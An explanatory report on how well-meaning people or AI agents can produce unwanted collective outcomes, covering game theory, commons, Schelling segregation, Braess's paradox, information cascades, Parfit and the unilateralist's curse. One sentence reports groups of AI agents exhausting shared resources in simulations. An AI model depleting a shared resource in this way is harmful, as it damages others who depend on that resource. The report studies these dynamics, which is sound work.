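# Can a society of well-meaning people or AI agents be predicted or steered?

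## What would it mean to predict or steer a society of well-meaning actors?

A group's outcome depends on what its members want and on how they affect one another, so people who mean no harm can produce a result that none of them wanted. Economists, sociologists and philosophers have tried for more than two centuries to explain when this happens, how well anyone can predict it and what would prevent it. Researchers have recently begun to ask the same questions about groups of AI agents, which are programs that act on people's behalf and send one another messages.

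The textbook *Economic Analysis of Social Issues* (Grant, 2019) illustrates the problem with a football crowd. Everyone in a packed stadium is sitting when the game begins. Then one fan in the front row stands and blocks the view of two or three people behind her. They stand too, which blocks another six or seven, and soon the whole stadium is standing and stays that way for the afternoon. Any one fan can see better by standing, but nobody sees better when everyone stands.

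The fans' motive is to see the game, and their choice is whether to sit or stand. They interact physically, because a fan who stands blocks the view of those behind and gives them a reason to stand too. A collective outcome is a property of the whole group, such as a price, a norm or the state of a shared resource. Here it is a stadium full of people standing on tired legs. A poll of every fan at the gate would have found nobody in favour of this. Steeper stands might have kept the same fans seated without changing what they wanted.

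### Equilibria that nobody likes

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can describe this compactly. Suppose Ann and Ben sit side by side at a concert, and the singer moves about the stage, so that each is sometimes in the other's line of sight. A view over a seated neighbour scores 5, a view level with the neighbour's scores 3, and a view blocked by a standing neighbour scores 1. Standing takes off 1 for the effort. The numbers are invented, and only their order affects what Ann and Ben do. Ann's score comes first in each cell.

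| | Ben sits | Ben stands |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann sits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Ann stands** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Ben sits, Ann gets 4 by standing and 3 by sitting. If Ben stands, she gets 2 by standing and 1 by sitting. She therefore stands whatever he does. Ben reasons the same way, so they get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by sitting. Both standing is a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no actor can gain by changing only its own choice. If both were sitting, either could gain by standing, so that isn't an equilibrium.

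An equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome. In *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1978) remarked that a hanged man is in equilibrium once he stops swinging. He added that a group may have several very different equilibria. For example, drivers may all keep left or all keep right. A forecaster may therefore be sure that a group will settle into an equilibrium without knowing which one.

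Ann and Ben face a collective action problem, where each member of a group does better by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off if they all make it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* uses a slightly broader definition, which covers any case where conflicting interests put at risk an outcome that would be better for every member. It contrasts these cases with coordination problems, where the obstacle is missing information. For example, two friends whose interests don't conflict agree to meet at the cathedral, but one goes to St Patrick's and the other goes to St Brendan's.

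Collective action is harder in larger groups. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but a thousand people will hardly manage it, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. A person's best choice can also depend on what others do, unlike in Ann's table, where shirking is always best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of policing. A person may gain by not paying towards a police force that millions already support, but the same person may gain by joining a local vigilante group in a place with no police. In such cases, what people do depends on how many others are already doing it, so knowing their character is not enough to predict their behaviour.

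Some bad outcomes fall outside the definition. Over the centuries, all nations would be better off if they all cut emissions. But the old and rich people alive today leave most of the harm to the young and to people not yet born, so they are not worse off when emissions aren't cut. This is a conflict between winners and losers, and an agreement among people alive today might not fix it.

### Who counts as well-meaning

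Ann and Ben are well-meaning in a thin sense. Nobody could object to their private aims, and they wish no one ill. We need to explain how the harmless aims of people like them combine to cause harm.

An altruist also gives weight to other people's interests. If Ann cared about Ben's score as much as her own, she would compare totals: 6 when both sit, 5 when one stands, 4 when both do. She would stay in her seat whatever Ben did. Goodwill solves the problem in this example, but would it also work among strangers, who know little about one another's needs and may disagree about what is good? Schelling was doubtful about drawing lessons from small groups. A family can save hot water by taking short showers, he wrote, but perhaps this is because its members care about each other, have to pretend they do, or can watch each other. These reasons are much weaker among people with "nothing in common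 but connected water pipes."

The remaining sense of "well-meaning" applies to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) that acts over many steps with tools such as a web browser, and can exchange messages with other agents. Developers commonly publish a behaviour specification, which describes how their model should act. An AI agent is well-meaning if it follows that specification when someone tests it alone. An agent can meet this definition whether or not it wants anything. Such a test, called an individual audit, leaves out the social setting in which the agent will later act. The question is therefore whether an agent that behaves well in the audit will also behave well where much of what it reads comes from other agents.

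A population of AI agents is a set of agents whose actions affect one another, through messages or through something they share, such as a market or a body of code. The agents may be copies of one model or a mixture of models from rival companies, and they may work for one owner or many. Copies have no close human counterpart because they lack the varied upbringings that people bring to a problem, and they may all make the same mistake at once.

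### Feedback and emergence

Both kinds of society have feedback, in which choices change the situation that later choices respond to. Schelling pointed out that a person may not notice that "my reaction to the environment is part of the environment." In the stadium, each fan who stands gives others a reason to stand, and how far the standing spreads depends on how many standing neighbours each fan will put up with before standing too. The sociologist Mark Granovetter built a theory of crowds on this number.

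The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* retells a gentler example from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Someone walks through a wood by the easiest route and tramples the undergrowth slightly. The next walker, also looking for the easiest route, is a little more likely to go the same way, and tramples it further. After enough walkers there is a path, though nobody planned its route or meant to make one.

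The path is an emergent property of the group's activity as a whole. It arises from the way the members affect one another, and none of them needs to intend it. People's individual choices about where to walk are enough to explain it. Emergence doesn't always benefit the group. The walkers gained something useful and the football fans did not, though the mechanism was much the same, with each person's choice making the same choice more attractive to the next.

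### Four kinds of prediction

Could anyone have predicted the path? It depends on what the forecaster is offering.

An exact prediction would give the route tree by tree, or the price of wheat in a market on a given day. In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, Hayek (1974) argued that such predictions usually cannot be made for societies. The result depends on the properties of each member and on how the members are connected, so predicting it requires facts about each member, not just averages, and no observer can collect all those facts. He cited sixteenth-century Spanish schoolmen, who held that the "mathematical price" of a thing depended on so many circumstances that only God could know it.

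A forecaster who can't predict the exact outcome may still be able to state the odds of each one, as with the roll of a fair die. In *Prediction and explanation in social systems* (2017), Hofman, Sharma and Watts asked how far social outcomes resemble a die roll, as opposed to the return of Halley's Comet, which astronomers can predict precisely. They imagined a "luck world" in which the quality of a book or song has little to do with its success. Even a perfect forecaster there would do little better than to predict average success for every item, so failing to pick the next bestseller would not be evidence of a bad theory.

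Predicting the effect of a change is another task. It requires comparing what would happen with the change and without it, and the comparison can be right even when the forecast of either outcome is poor. For example, an economist who cannot predict next month's wheat price can still expect an early frost to raise it above what it would otherwise have been, because a smaller harvest makes buyers compete more and sellers compete less.

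Last, one can predict a general pattern, such as that a path will form somewhere in a wood that many people cross. Hayek called such statements "pattern predictions" and thought that economists should often be content with them. He preferred "true but imperfect knowledge" to seemingly exact knowledge that was likely to be false. Pattern predictions can be tested, since a wood that many people crossed for years without leaving a path would count against the theory. But this one is too general for a landowner to use in deciding where to put a gate.

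These distinctions matter because the same data can make prediction look successful or unsuccessful, depending on the task. Hofman and colleagues showed this with all the Twitter posts from February 2015 that linked to the 100 most popular websites. They used one simple model, which forecast how widely a post would spread from the past record of the person who started it. A researcher who kept only some of the posts and scored the model on how well it separated successes from failures could have called it extremely accurate, while one who used all the posts and forecast the size of the spread would have concluded that 60% of the variation remained unexplained. Neither would have made a mistake. Other researchers watch a post spread for a while before they forecast its final reach, which improves the score but no longer shows what made the post succeed.

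### Three ways to steer

Steering a society means deliberately changing its collective outcome. One way is to change the actors. Plato made an early proposal of this kind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. His Socrates argues that justice is part of a person's own good, so someone who properly understood their interests would not want to cheat.

In 1651, Thomas Hobbes proposed leaving people's motives as they were and changing the rules, with a sovereign strong enough to make attacking one's neighbours against one's interest. An institution is the set of rules, monitoring and sanctions under which actors interact, and it need not be imposed on unwilling people. Schelling wrote about hockey players who would not wear helmets voluntarily. In an interview with the Richmond Fed, he called this a case in which "everyone might wish to be compelled" to do what they would not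 do individually.

One can also steer actors by changing only what they know. One phone call reunites the friends at the two cathedrals, but more information doesn't help Ann and Ben, who can both see the whole table and stand up anyway. Information can still matter in collective action problems when people are willing to do their part as long as others do theirs. Schelling thought such people had a limited tolerance for even the suspicion of cheating, so evidence that others are doing their part might keep them cooperating.

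Steering a society requires predicting the effect of a change, though often not exactly. But the members respond to being steered. In *The Man of System*, a passage from his *Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Adam Smith described a reformer who thinks he can arrange people like chess pieces and forgets that in society every piece "has a principle of motion of its own." Smith thought reform could still work if the legislator and the people had similar aims, and he expected society would then go on "easily and harmoniously."

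### Where the question came from

Smith belonged to a circle of Scottish writers who had noticed that much of social life arises without anyone designing it. In *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), Adam Ferguson wrote that nations stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design." His own examples are mixed, though later admirers read the passage as praise for unplanned order. In one, the first man to claim a field for his heirs unknowingly laid the foundation of civil law. In another, the first man to follow a leader set an example of lasting subordination, which the greedy and the arrogant would later exploit.

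The best-known statement of the hopeful side came nine years later in *The Wealth of Nations*, where Smith wrote that a merchant who seeks only his own gain is led "by an invisible hand" to promote an end he never intended. Smith added that by pursuing his own interest the merchant "frequently" serves society better than when he means to. People tend to forget the word "frequently", which limits the claim to some circumstances and allows for cases like the stadium.

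In 1936, the American sociologist Robert K. Merton published *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, which lists five reasons why deliberate action goes astray: ignorance, error, a preoccupation with immediate interests, basic values that require or forbid certain acts regardless of the consequences, and predictions that defeat themselves. The last is peculiar to societies, because people can respond to forecasts about them. A public forecast of trouble, for example, may lead people to prevent it. Merton did not think these problems ruled out social planning in general. His list also doesn't fully cover the concert, where Ann and Ben can foresee exactly what will happen even though they don't want it.

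These questions rest on an older dispute about whether facts about societies are really facts about individuals. Émile Durkheim, one of the founders of sociology, held that we should look for the cause of a social fact in earlier social facts, not in individual minds. Max Weber held that only individuals act for reasons that others can understand, so an explanation must ultimately rest on what individuals did and why. Hayek and the philosopher Karl Popper took Weber's side in the mid-twentieth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences*, hardly anyone now thinks that social explanations alone are enough. The current dispute is between those who want only individual explanations and those who think social science needs both.

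This report doesn't need to settle most of that dispute, because the two camps largely agree on the point that matters most for prediction, which is that individuals and their relations determine the social facts. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a football club cannot become a golf club unless something changes in its members' beliefs, their relations to one another, or the like. But examining each member alone may not be enough to predict what they will do together, because it leaves out the relations between them.

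## How can people who mean no harm produce an outcome nobody wants?

Ann and Ben each lost a point by standing up at a concert. Larger groups can fall into the same trap. There are also similar traps in which nobody is tempted to shirk, including some where people only want company, a quick drive home or a good meal.

### Shared funds and shared pastures

Economists often study the trap with a public goods game. A public good, such as clean air, is something that everyone in a group can enjoy whether or not they helped to pay for it. In the game, ten people start with 10 units of money each and decide how much to put into a common fund. The organiser triples the fund and shares it equally among all ten, including those who gave nothing. If everyone gives everything, the fund grows from 100 units to 300 and each person leaves with 30. If nobody gives, each leaves with 10.

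Everyone would rather have 30 than 10. But a unit put into the fund becomes 3 units split ten ways, so the giver gets back only 0.3. Someone who keeps all 10 units while the other nine give everything gets 27 from the fund and leaves with 37. If only one person gives everything and the others give nothing, that person leaves with 3. Keeping a unit pays 0.7 more than giving it, whatever the others do. If all ten just want as much money as they can get, they end up with 10 each, though none of them wishes the others any harm.

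Olson (1965), an economist, used this reasoning in *The Logic of Collective Action* to argue that self-interested people in a large group will not act for the common good unless someone forces them to or offers each of them a separate reward for taking part. This contradicted a common assumption in the social sciences that people who share an interest will act on it because they would all gain. Olson thought his claim held even when people agree unanimously on the goal and on how to reach it. For example, all the workers in a trade want higher wages, but a worker who pays no union dues gets the higher wage too. Olson concluded that most unions need some form of compulsory membership to survive. If he was right, a forecaster who asks people what they want will learn little about whether they will get it.

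Small groups are different because giving can benefit the giver. In the game, a giver's return on each unit is 3 divided by the number of players. With two players it is 1.5, so each gains by giving even if the other gives nothing. With three players a giver breaks even, and with four a giver loses. Olson expected small groups to provide some of what they wanted, though usually too little. He also noticed that the members with the most at stake tend to contribute more than their share while the others benefit and contribute less, which he called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

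People who take from a shared resource can fall into the same trap. *Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) borrows an example from an 1833 pamphlet, in which herdsmen share a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds, which Hardin counted as nearly +1. Hardin counted the total loss from the extra grazing as −1, but all the herdsmen share it, so the owner bears only a fraction. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals, and Hardin concluded that this ruins them all.

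With these numbers, the herdsmen as a group would break even, because an extra animal is worth 1 and does 1 unit of damage in total. They lose only if it does more damage than it is worth. Suppose it does 3 units of damage, spread evenly over ten herdsmen. Its owner gains 1 and loses 0.3, while the group loses 2 overall. If all ten add an animal, each gains 1 and loses 3. This is the public goods game again, where a player who keeps a unit gains 1 and all ten players lose 0.3 each.

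Hardin also thought the herds would grow without limit, but the arithmetic doesn't show that. As the grass thins, each extra animal is worth less, and a herdsman will stop adding animals when another would earn him less than his share of the damage it does. By then there are far too many animals for the good of the group, but the pasture may survive. Hardin's pasture also has no rules. The real commons that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom later studied did have rules, and users kept many of these commons in good order. Groups of AI agents have exhausted shared resources in simulations without effective rules.

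In Hardin's account, a commons can fail without the herdsmen becoming any greedier. He supposed that it might work well for centuries because war, poaching and disease kept the numbers of people and animals low. Once peace and better health let those numbers grow, the same habits begin to destroy the pasture. He concluded that whether an act is right depends on the state of the system at the time. When bison were plentiful, an American plainsman who killed one, ate only the tongue and left the rest was hardly being wasteful, but it would be appalling to do the same with only a few thousand left.

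Pollution works the same way, except that people put something into the commons instead of taking something out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one person who pollutes less makes too little difference for anyone to notice, including that person.

### Mild preferences and divided neighbourhoods

Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, asked what happens when two groups share a town and people don't mind the other group but don't want to be outnumbered. He worked it out by hand, and told readers they could check the results in about ten minutes with a roll of pennies, a roll of nickels and a large sheet of paper.

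The town is a grid of squares, some of them empty. A resident's neighbours are the people in the squares that touch their own, up to eight of them. A resident is content if at least half of their neighbours belong to their own group. Discontented residents take turns moving to the nearest empty square where they would be content. Nobody anticipates what the others will do.

Here is a small town with five residents of type X and five of type O. Dots mark the empty squares, and discontented residents take their turns from left to right and top to bottom.

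```
Start      Move 1     Move 2     Move 3     Move 4
. X . X    . X . X    . X . X    . X . X    . X . X
X . O X    X . . X    X . X .    X . X .    X X X .
O X . O    O X O O    O X O O    . X O O    . . O O
O . O .    O . O .    O . O .    O O O .    O O O .
```

Six of the ten are content at the start. The O in the second row is not, because four of its five neighbours are X. It moves down one square, where two of its four neighbours are O. The X at the right end of the second row has one X among its three neighbours, so it moves one square left. Then the O at the left of the third row moves diagonally down, and the X beside it moves up.

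After four moves everyone is content, but all the X residents now live in the top half of the town and all the O residents in the bottom half. The average share of a resident's neighbours who belong to the resident's own group has risen from 44% to 86%, though nobody asked for more than half. Everyone began with at least one neighbour from the other group, and six of the ten residents now have none.

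Schelling's own board had 208 squares and 138 residents, placed at random. At first, about half of the average resident's neighbours were of the same type. He played the game twice from the same starting position, moving people in a different order each time. The average rose to just over 80% in one run and about 90% in the other. The order of moves greatly changed the map but not its general character. A forecaster could therefore predict that the town will divide, but not which group will live on which street.

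The separation is much stronger than the preference partly because residents have a minimum but no maximum. Someone who wanted 50% and got 90% has no reason to move back. Each move also affects other people. A resident who moves makes their own group scarcer in the old neighbourhood, which may push someone else below half, and makes the other group scarcer in the new one. Schelling found only slight separation when people wanted about a third of their neighbours to be like themselves, and striking separation when they wanted half. When people demand more, more of them are discontented at the start, each mover ends up among more of their own group, and each move upsets more of the people who had been content. These effects compound, so separation rises steeply as the demand goes from about 35% to 50%.

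People's motives are also hard to infer from the map. In another version, residents wanted three neighbours like themselves and did not care how many of the other group lived nearby. About 75% of their neighbours still came from their own group, much as if they had insisted on not being outnumbered. Someone who saw only the finished map could not tell which rule had produced it, or whether the residents disliked each other.

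None of this shows that real cities divided in this way. Schelling left out two other causes of segregation: organised discrimination, and differences in income that sort people into cheaper and more expensive districts. He said his own mechanism might be the least important of the three. In the United States, governments, lenders and property owners deliberately kept Black families out of white neighbourhoods. An online research notebook, *The Schelling Model* (2012), calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has "absolutely nothing to do with" how American racial segregation began. The model can't refute that historical judgement, because it shows only that mild preferences would be enough to divide a town.

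The model may be more useful for understanding why segregation lasts. Suppose two groups already live entirely apart, for whatever reason, and people would accept being in a minority but not a tiny one. Then nobody wants to be the first to move, though many would be happy to be the twentieth. Schelling therefore warned that segregation caused by economic differences between the groups might persist after those differences were removed.

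### A new road that slows everyone down

Drivers affect each other more simply, by getting in each other's way. In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess described a road network where adding a road makes everyone's journey longer. *The Braess Paradox* (Nagurney and Nagurney, 2020) explains that this can happen only when drivers choose their routes independently.

The standard example, which appears in Futility Closet's *Braess' Paradox* (2016), has 4,000 drivers who travel from Start to End. They can go through town A or through town B. Each route has one narrow road and one wide road:

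| Road | Journey time |
|---|---|
| Start to A (narrow) | 1 minute for every 100 cars |
| A to End (wide) | 45 minutes, whatever the traffic |
| Start to B (wide) | 45 minutes, whatever the traffic |
| B to End (narrow) | 1 minute for every 100 cars |

The drivers split evenly, because if one route had more cars, it would be slower and some drivers would switch. With 2,000 cars on each narrow road, everyone takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

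Now the planners open a road from A to B, so short that it takes no time to drive. A driver at Start can reach B in 45 minutes by the wide road, or can take the narrow road to A and cross over. Going through A is always faster, because the narrow road takes only 40 minutes even with all 4,000 cars on it. For the same reason, a driver at A gets to End faster by crossing to B and taking the narrow road than by taking the wide road. All 4,000 drivers therefore use both narrow roads, and everyone's journey takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes.

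The new road has made every driver's trip 15 minutes longer, and no driver can get that time back alone. *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem*, from the Heidelberg mathematics lab HEGL, shows that a driver who returns to the old route through A would still spend 40 minutes on the first narrow road and then 45 on the wide one, for a total of 85 minutes, 5 more than before the switch. The switch would also take one car off the road from B to End, saving each of the other 3,999 drivers a hundredth of a minute, or about 40 minutes in total. A driver who cared about strangers' time as much as their own would lose 5 minutes to save the others 40, but a driver who only wants to get home has no reason to.

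Economists and computer scientists measure this kind of waste with the price of anarchy, which here is the total travel time at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total possible. A planner who could give orders would minimize the total by sending 500 drivers across the new road and 1,750 along each of the old routes. The 500 would take 45 minutes and the rest would take 67.5, for an average of 64.7, slightly less than the 65 minutes each driver would take without the new road. The equilibrium average is 80 minutes, so the price of anarchy is 80 divided by 64.7, or about 1.24. Before the road opened it was exactly 1, because the drivers' own choices already minimized total travel time. The planner's arrangement would not last without orders, because each of the other 3,500 drivers could save time by switching to the new road.

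Roughgarden's *Routing Games* surveys proven upper bounds on this waste for different kinds of network. If each road's journey time is constant or rises in a straight line with traffic, and each car is a tiny part of the traffic, the price of anarchy can never exceed 4/3. A forecaster who knows that these conditions hold can therefore limit the possible waste without knowing how the roads are laid out.

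The effect of a new road is harder to predict because it depends on how many people drive. With 2,000 drivers instead of 4,000, the same shortcut would cut everyone's journey from 55 minutes to 40. With 3,000, it would make no difference. A town could therefore build a road that works well for years, then grow so much that closing the road would shorten journeys.

Some cities seem to have been in this position. Traffic improved in Seoul, Stuttgart and New York after they closed roads, according to Third Bit's *Braess's Paradox* (2026). These comparisons are only suggestive, because some people may have changed how or when they travelled. Researchers can also model real street maps. *Environmental Networks*, Sadler's lecture slides for a course at MIT, includes a map from a study by Youn and colleagues that marks the streets whose closure should reduce congestion.

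### Ignoring one's own evidence

The drivers know exactly how long each road takes. People who are less certain often look at what others have done. This is usually sensible, but it can lead a whole group to make the same mistake, even if every member reasons perfectly and nobody gains from anyone else's error. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed how this happens in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, and Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar theory in the same year.

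Suppose people arrive one at a time outside two restaurants, A and B. One is better, but without a tip there is no reason to favour either. Each person gets a private tip from a friend, with a two in three chance of being right. Everyone can see which restaurants the earlier arrivals chose, but not what tips they had.

The first person follows her tip, so everyone behind her can work out what it was. If the second person's tip matches her choice, he makes the same choice. If it conflicts with her choice, the two tips cancel out and he tosses a coin.

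Now suppose both have chosen A, but the third person's tip is for B. She has to ask how likely it was that she would see two people choose A:

- If A is better, the first person had a 2/3 chance of a tip for A. The second person had a 5/6 chance of choosing A after that, made up of 2/3 for a tip for A and 1/6 for a tip for B followed by a coin that came up A. Multiplying 2/3 by 5/6 gives 5/9.
- If B is better, the first person had a 1/3 chance of a tip for A. The second person then had a 2/3 chance of choosing A, made up of 1/3 for a tip for A and 1/3 for a tip for B followed by the coin. Multiplying 1/3 by 2/3 gives 2/9.

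What she has seen therefore favours A by 5 to 2, while her own tip favours B by 2 to 1. Together, they favour A by 5 to 4, so she goes to A despite her tip.

She would also have gone to A if her tip had been for A, so the fourth person learns nothing about her tip from her choice. He is in the same position she was in and goes to A as well, as does everyone after him. This is an information cascade, in which a person's best choice no longer depends on their own evidence.

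The whole queue ends up at the wrong restaurant 2 times in 7, or about 29% of the time. Suppose A is better. The first two people both choose A 5 times in 9, both choose B 2 times in 9, and split 2 times in 9. After a split, the third person knows that the first two tips pointed in opposite directions, so she is in the same position as the first person and the process starts again. Eventually a pair agrees, and the odds are 5 to 2 that they agree on A.

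Someone who ignored everyone else and followed their own tip would be wrong 33% of the time, so watching a thousand other people choose has hardly helped. A long queue would almost certainly get the right answer if people could see one another's tips, but most of that information stays private.

Cascades start quickly. The chance that none has started after ten people is less than one in a thousand. The result can depend on the order in which people arrive. Two tips for A followed by two for B will fill restaurant A, but the reverse order will fill restaurant B. A cascade is easy to break, however many people have joined it. If everyone is choosing A and someone publicly announces one more tip for B, the next person whose own tip is for B will go there. Bikhchandani and colleagues thought this could explain why a fashion can seem universal and then suddenly disappear.

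By the same arithmetic, a group can do worse when one member is better informed. If everyone knows that the first person's tip is slightly more reliable than the others', they will all follow her even when their own tips disagree. The whole queue then relies on one tip and is wrong almost 33% of the time. Stubbornness can help. If people whose evidence is evenly balanced always followed their own tip instead of tossing a coin, the group would be wrong only 20% of the time.

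*Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a 2021 review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, reports that patients waiting for a transplant have refused good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had refused them. The judges of the ancient Jewish high court seem to have recognized this danger. According to the Talmud, the most junior judge voted first so that the others' opinions could not sway him.

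According to the review, Banerjee's version differs in that people choose from a continuous range of options and get nothing unless they are exactly right. Copying a choice that might be exactly right is then better than choosing a nearby option, so people can all end up making the same wrong choice.

Real people break cascades much more often than the theory predicts. In *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues had groups of 20 or 40 students guess in turn which of two urns a computer was using. Each student saw the colour of one ball drawn from that urn and all the earlier guesses, and earned a dollar for a right answer and ten cents for a wrong one. When each ball had a two-in-three chance of indicating the right urn, as in the restaurant example, the first cascade lasted to the end in only 20 of 150 rounds.

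Most of the students who broke a cascade had seen a ball that contradicted it, so their guesses gave useful information to the students after them. When a wrong cascade broke, the next one was right more than 21% of the time, whereas a right cascade that broke was followed by a wrong one less than 6% of the time. The longer groups therefore tended to move towards the truth. The figure of 2 in 7 is correct for people who reason flawlessly and expect everyone else to, but a group of ordinary people may do better in the long run because some of them give the ball they saw more weight than they should.

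### When private aims help other people

In each case, the damage comes from an effect on others that the person choosing has no reason to count. Economists call this an externality. In the public goods game, 2.7 of the 3 units that a gift produces go to other people, and on the pasture, 2.7 of the 3 units of damage fall on other people. A driver who takes the new road saves 5 minutes but delays the other drivers by 40. In Schelling's town, a resident who moves changes the mix in two neighbourhoods without consulting the people who live in either. The third person outside the restaurants makes the best choice for herself, but in doing so withholds her tip from everyone behind her.

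In a market, a price can make people take account of such effects. Suppose someone will sell a bicycle for 40 or more, and it is worth 60 to one buyer and 90 to another. The second buyer gets it only by offering more than 60, its worth to the first buyer. The price makes the second buyer take account of a stranger's loss without knowing or caring about the stranger. Smith had this kind of case in mind when he wrote about the invisible hand. The economist Avinash Dixit, quoted by Econlib, called Olson's collective action problems arguably the most important class of the invisible hand's failures.

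Sometimes a collective action problem makes a market work. Suppose ten bakers can each make a loaf for 1 and all sell it for 3. Any of them can win customers from the rest by charging 2.90. The others then have to cut their prices too, and the price falls towards 1. The bakers are in the same trap as Ann and Ben. They would all prefer to keep the price at 3 and none of them can do it alone, but their customers get cheap bread. Whether "nobody wants" an outcome therefore depends on who is counted. Olson studied lobbies that cost the rest of society more than they won for their members, and society is better off if the members of such lobbies fail to organise.

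The bakers' competition serves their customers because bread has a price. But bakers usually pay nothing for the smoke from their ovens, so the competition that makes bread cheap also gives each baker a reason to burn the cheapest fuel, however dirty it is.

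## Would the problem disappear if everyone cared about everyone?

Ann stays in her seat if she counts Ben's score as heavily as her own, but she doesn't need to care about him that much. Suppose she adds a fraction α of his score to hers, so that α is 0 if she is selfish and 1 if she counts both scores equally. If Ben sits, she gets 3 + 3α by sitting and 4 + α by standing. If he stands, she gets 1 + 4α by sitting and 2 + 2α by standing. In both cases, sitting is better when α is above one half.

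That threshold is the 1 point Ann loses by sitting divided by the 2 points Ben gains. Biologists use the same ratio in Hamilton's rule, under which an animal should help a relative when the relative's gain, multiplied by their degree of relatedness, exceeds what the animal loses. *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2014) cites the rule in support of a similar model.

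In the public goods game, a player loses 0.7 on every unit given while the other nine gain 2.7 between them, so giving is worthwhile to anyone who values other people's money at just over a quarter of their own. The driver who could lose 5 minutes to save the others 40 in total would do so if she valued their time at more than an eighth of her own. In the restaurant example, someone who cared about the people choosing after her might follow her own tip so that they could learn from it.

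Moderate goodwill would therefore be enough to escape several of the traps. But Ann's case is easy because she cares about the person she affects, knows what her choice does to him, and can improve matters by sitting down whether or not he joins her. People can be thoroughly well-meaning even when none of these conditions holds.

### Parents who put their own children first

Most of us care more about some people than about others, and think we should. The philosopher Parfit (1984) showed in *Reasons and Persons* that parents who put their own children first can leave all the children worse off.

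In his simplest case, two parents who cannot communicate must each choose between saving their own child from some harm and saving the other's child from a somewhat greater one. For an invented example, suppose Maya and Tom each have a child, and each child is about to catch two illnesses, one lasting two weeks and the other three. Each parent can protect their own child from the shorter illness or the other's child from the longer one. The table shows the weeks of illness for each child, with Maya's first.

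| | Tom protects his own child | Tom protects Maya's child |
|---|---|---|
| **Maya protects her own child** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Maya protects Tom's child** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Maya and Tom each spare their own child two weeks of illness by putting that child first, whatever the other parent does. When both do this, both children are ill for three weeks, when they could have been ill for two. The parents are in the same position as Ann and Ben, though neither is thinking of themselves.

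Parfit thought cases with only two parents were rare but larger ones were common. Poor fishermen who overfish to feed their children can end up with hungrier children. Lawyers who each put their own client first can get a worse result for all their clients, and governments that each put their own citizens first can leave all their citizens worse off.

He called a moral theory "directly collectively self-defeating" if everyone successfully following it would leave each person further from achieving the aims it gives them than if nobody had followed it. This is true of common-sense morality, which gives people special duties to those close to them or in their care, such as their children, friends and patients, but not of a theory that gives everyone the same aims. If Maya and Tom both wanted the two children together to have the fewest weeks of illness, each would protect the other's child.

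Parfit thought that being self-defeating in this way was a fault in a moral theory, but not in the theory of rational self-interest, which is only about what is rational for one person. On most views morality is about how we should all act, so he thought a moral theory had to work when everyone followed it.

He therefore proposed revising common-sense morality for these cases. Ideally, Maya and Tom should each protect the other's child. When some people won't do their part, each person should still do it if they believe at least *k* people will. Here *k* is the smallest number of people who can do their part and have their own children end up better off than if nobody had.

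Suppose ten parents play the public goods game for their children. If three give all 10 units, each child gets 9 from the fund, so the contributors' children have less than the 10 they would have had without the fund. With four contributors each child gets 12, so *k* is 4. Yet any of those four could have got 19 for their own child by withholding, so love for the child gives them no reason to contribute, and they need the moral rule as well. Even if all ten accept the rule, a forecaster can't tell whether they will contribute, because all of them will give if they expect one another to, and none will otherwise.

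Parfit did not think people could avoid every such loss. He imagined two strangers with four children each, all eight in mortal danger. Each parent could save either one of their own children or three of the other's. If both saved the other's children, they would save six in total, but parents who love their children may be unable to do this and save only two. Parfit still thought it better on the whole that parents love their children.

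Several critics replied that common-sense morality needs no revision, because it already contains rules or assumptions that prevent such cases. *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat* (Hammerton, 2020) lists four of these critics and notes that Parfit made them a significant concession in 1986. Promises are one solution that common-sense morality already offers. If Maya and Tom could talk, each could do best for their own child by promising to protect the other's child in return for the same promise.

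Hammerton defends the revision against the charge that it is ad hoc. He draws on Parfit's view that moralists go wrong by judging each act separately and ignoring the combined effects of a set of acts, though he grants that other philosophers dispute this. The debate is about what Maya and Tom ought to do. Whichever side is right, if they do put their own children first and can't make a deal, the children will be ill for three weeks.

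### One mistaken volunteer is enough

People who cared about everyone equally would not have Maya and Tom's problem, but they could still disagree about what would do good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that such disagreements can be dangerous when any one person can act for the whole group.

Suppose ten scientists have made a discovery that would do more harm than good if published. All ten want only the common good, and each decides independently whether to publish. Each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that publishing would be beneficial. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 40%. With twenty scientists, it rises to 64%. In general, if *N* people each have a chance *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one makes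 it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

None of the scientists is selfish or biased towards publishing, but the most optimistic one decides for everybody. As a group making independent estimates grows, its highest estimate tends to get further above the true value, even though the average tends to get closer to it. Bostrom and colleagues modelled each person's estimate as the true value plus a random error from a bell curve. If an act's true value is one standard deviation below zero, one person alone will misjudge it as good about 16% of the time, and at least one person in a group of four will do so about 50% of the time.

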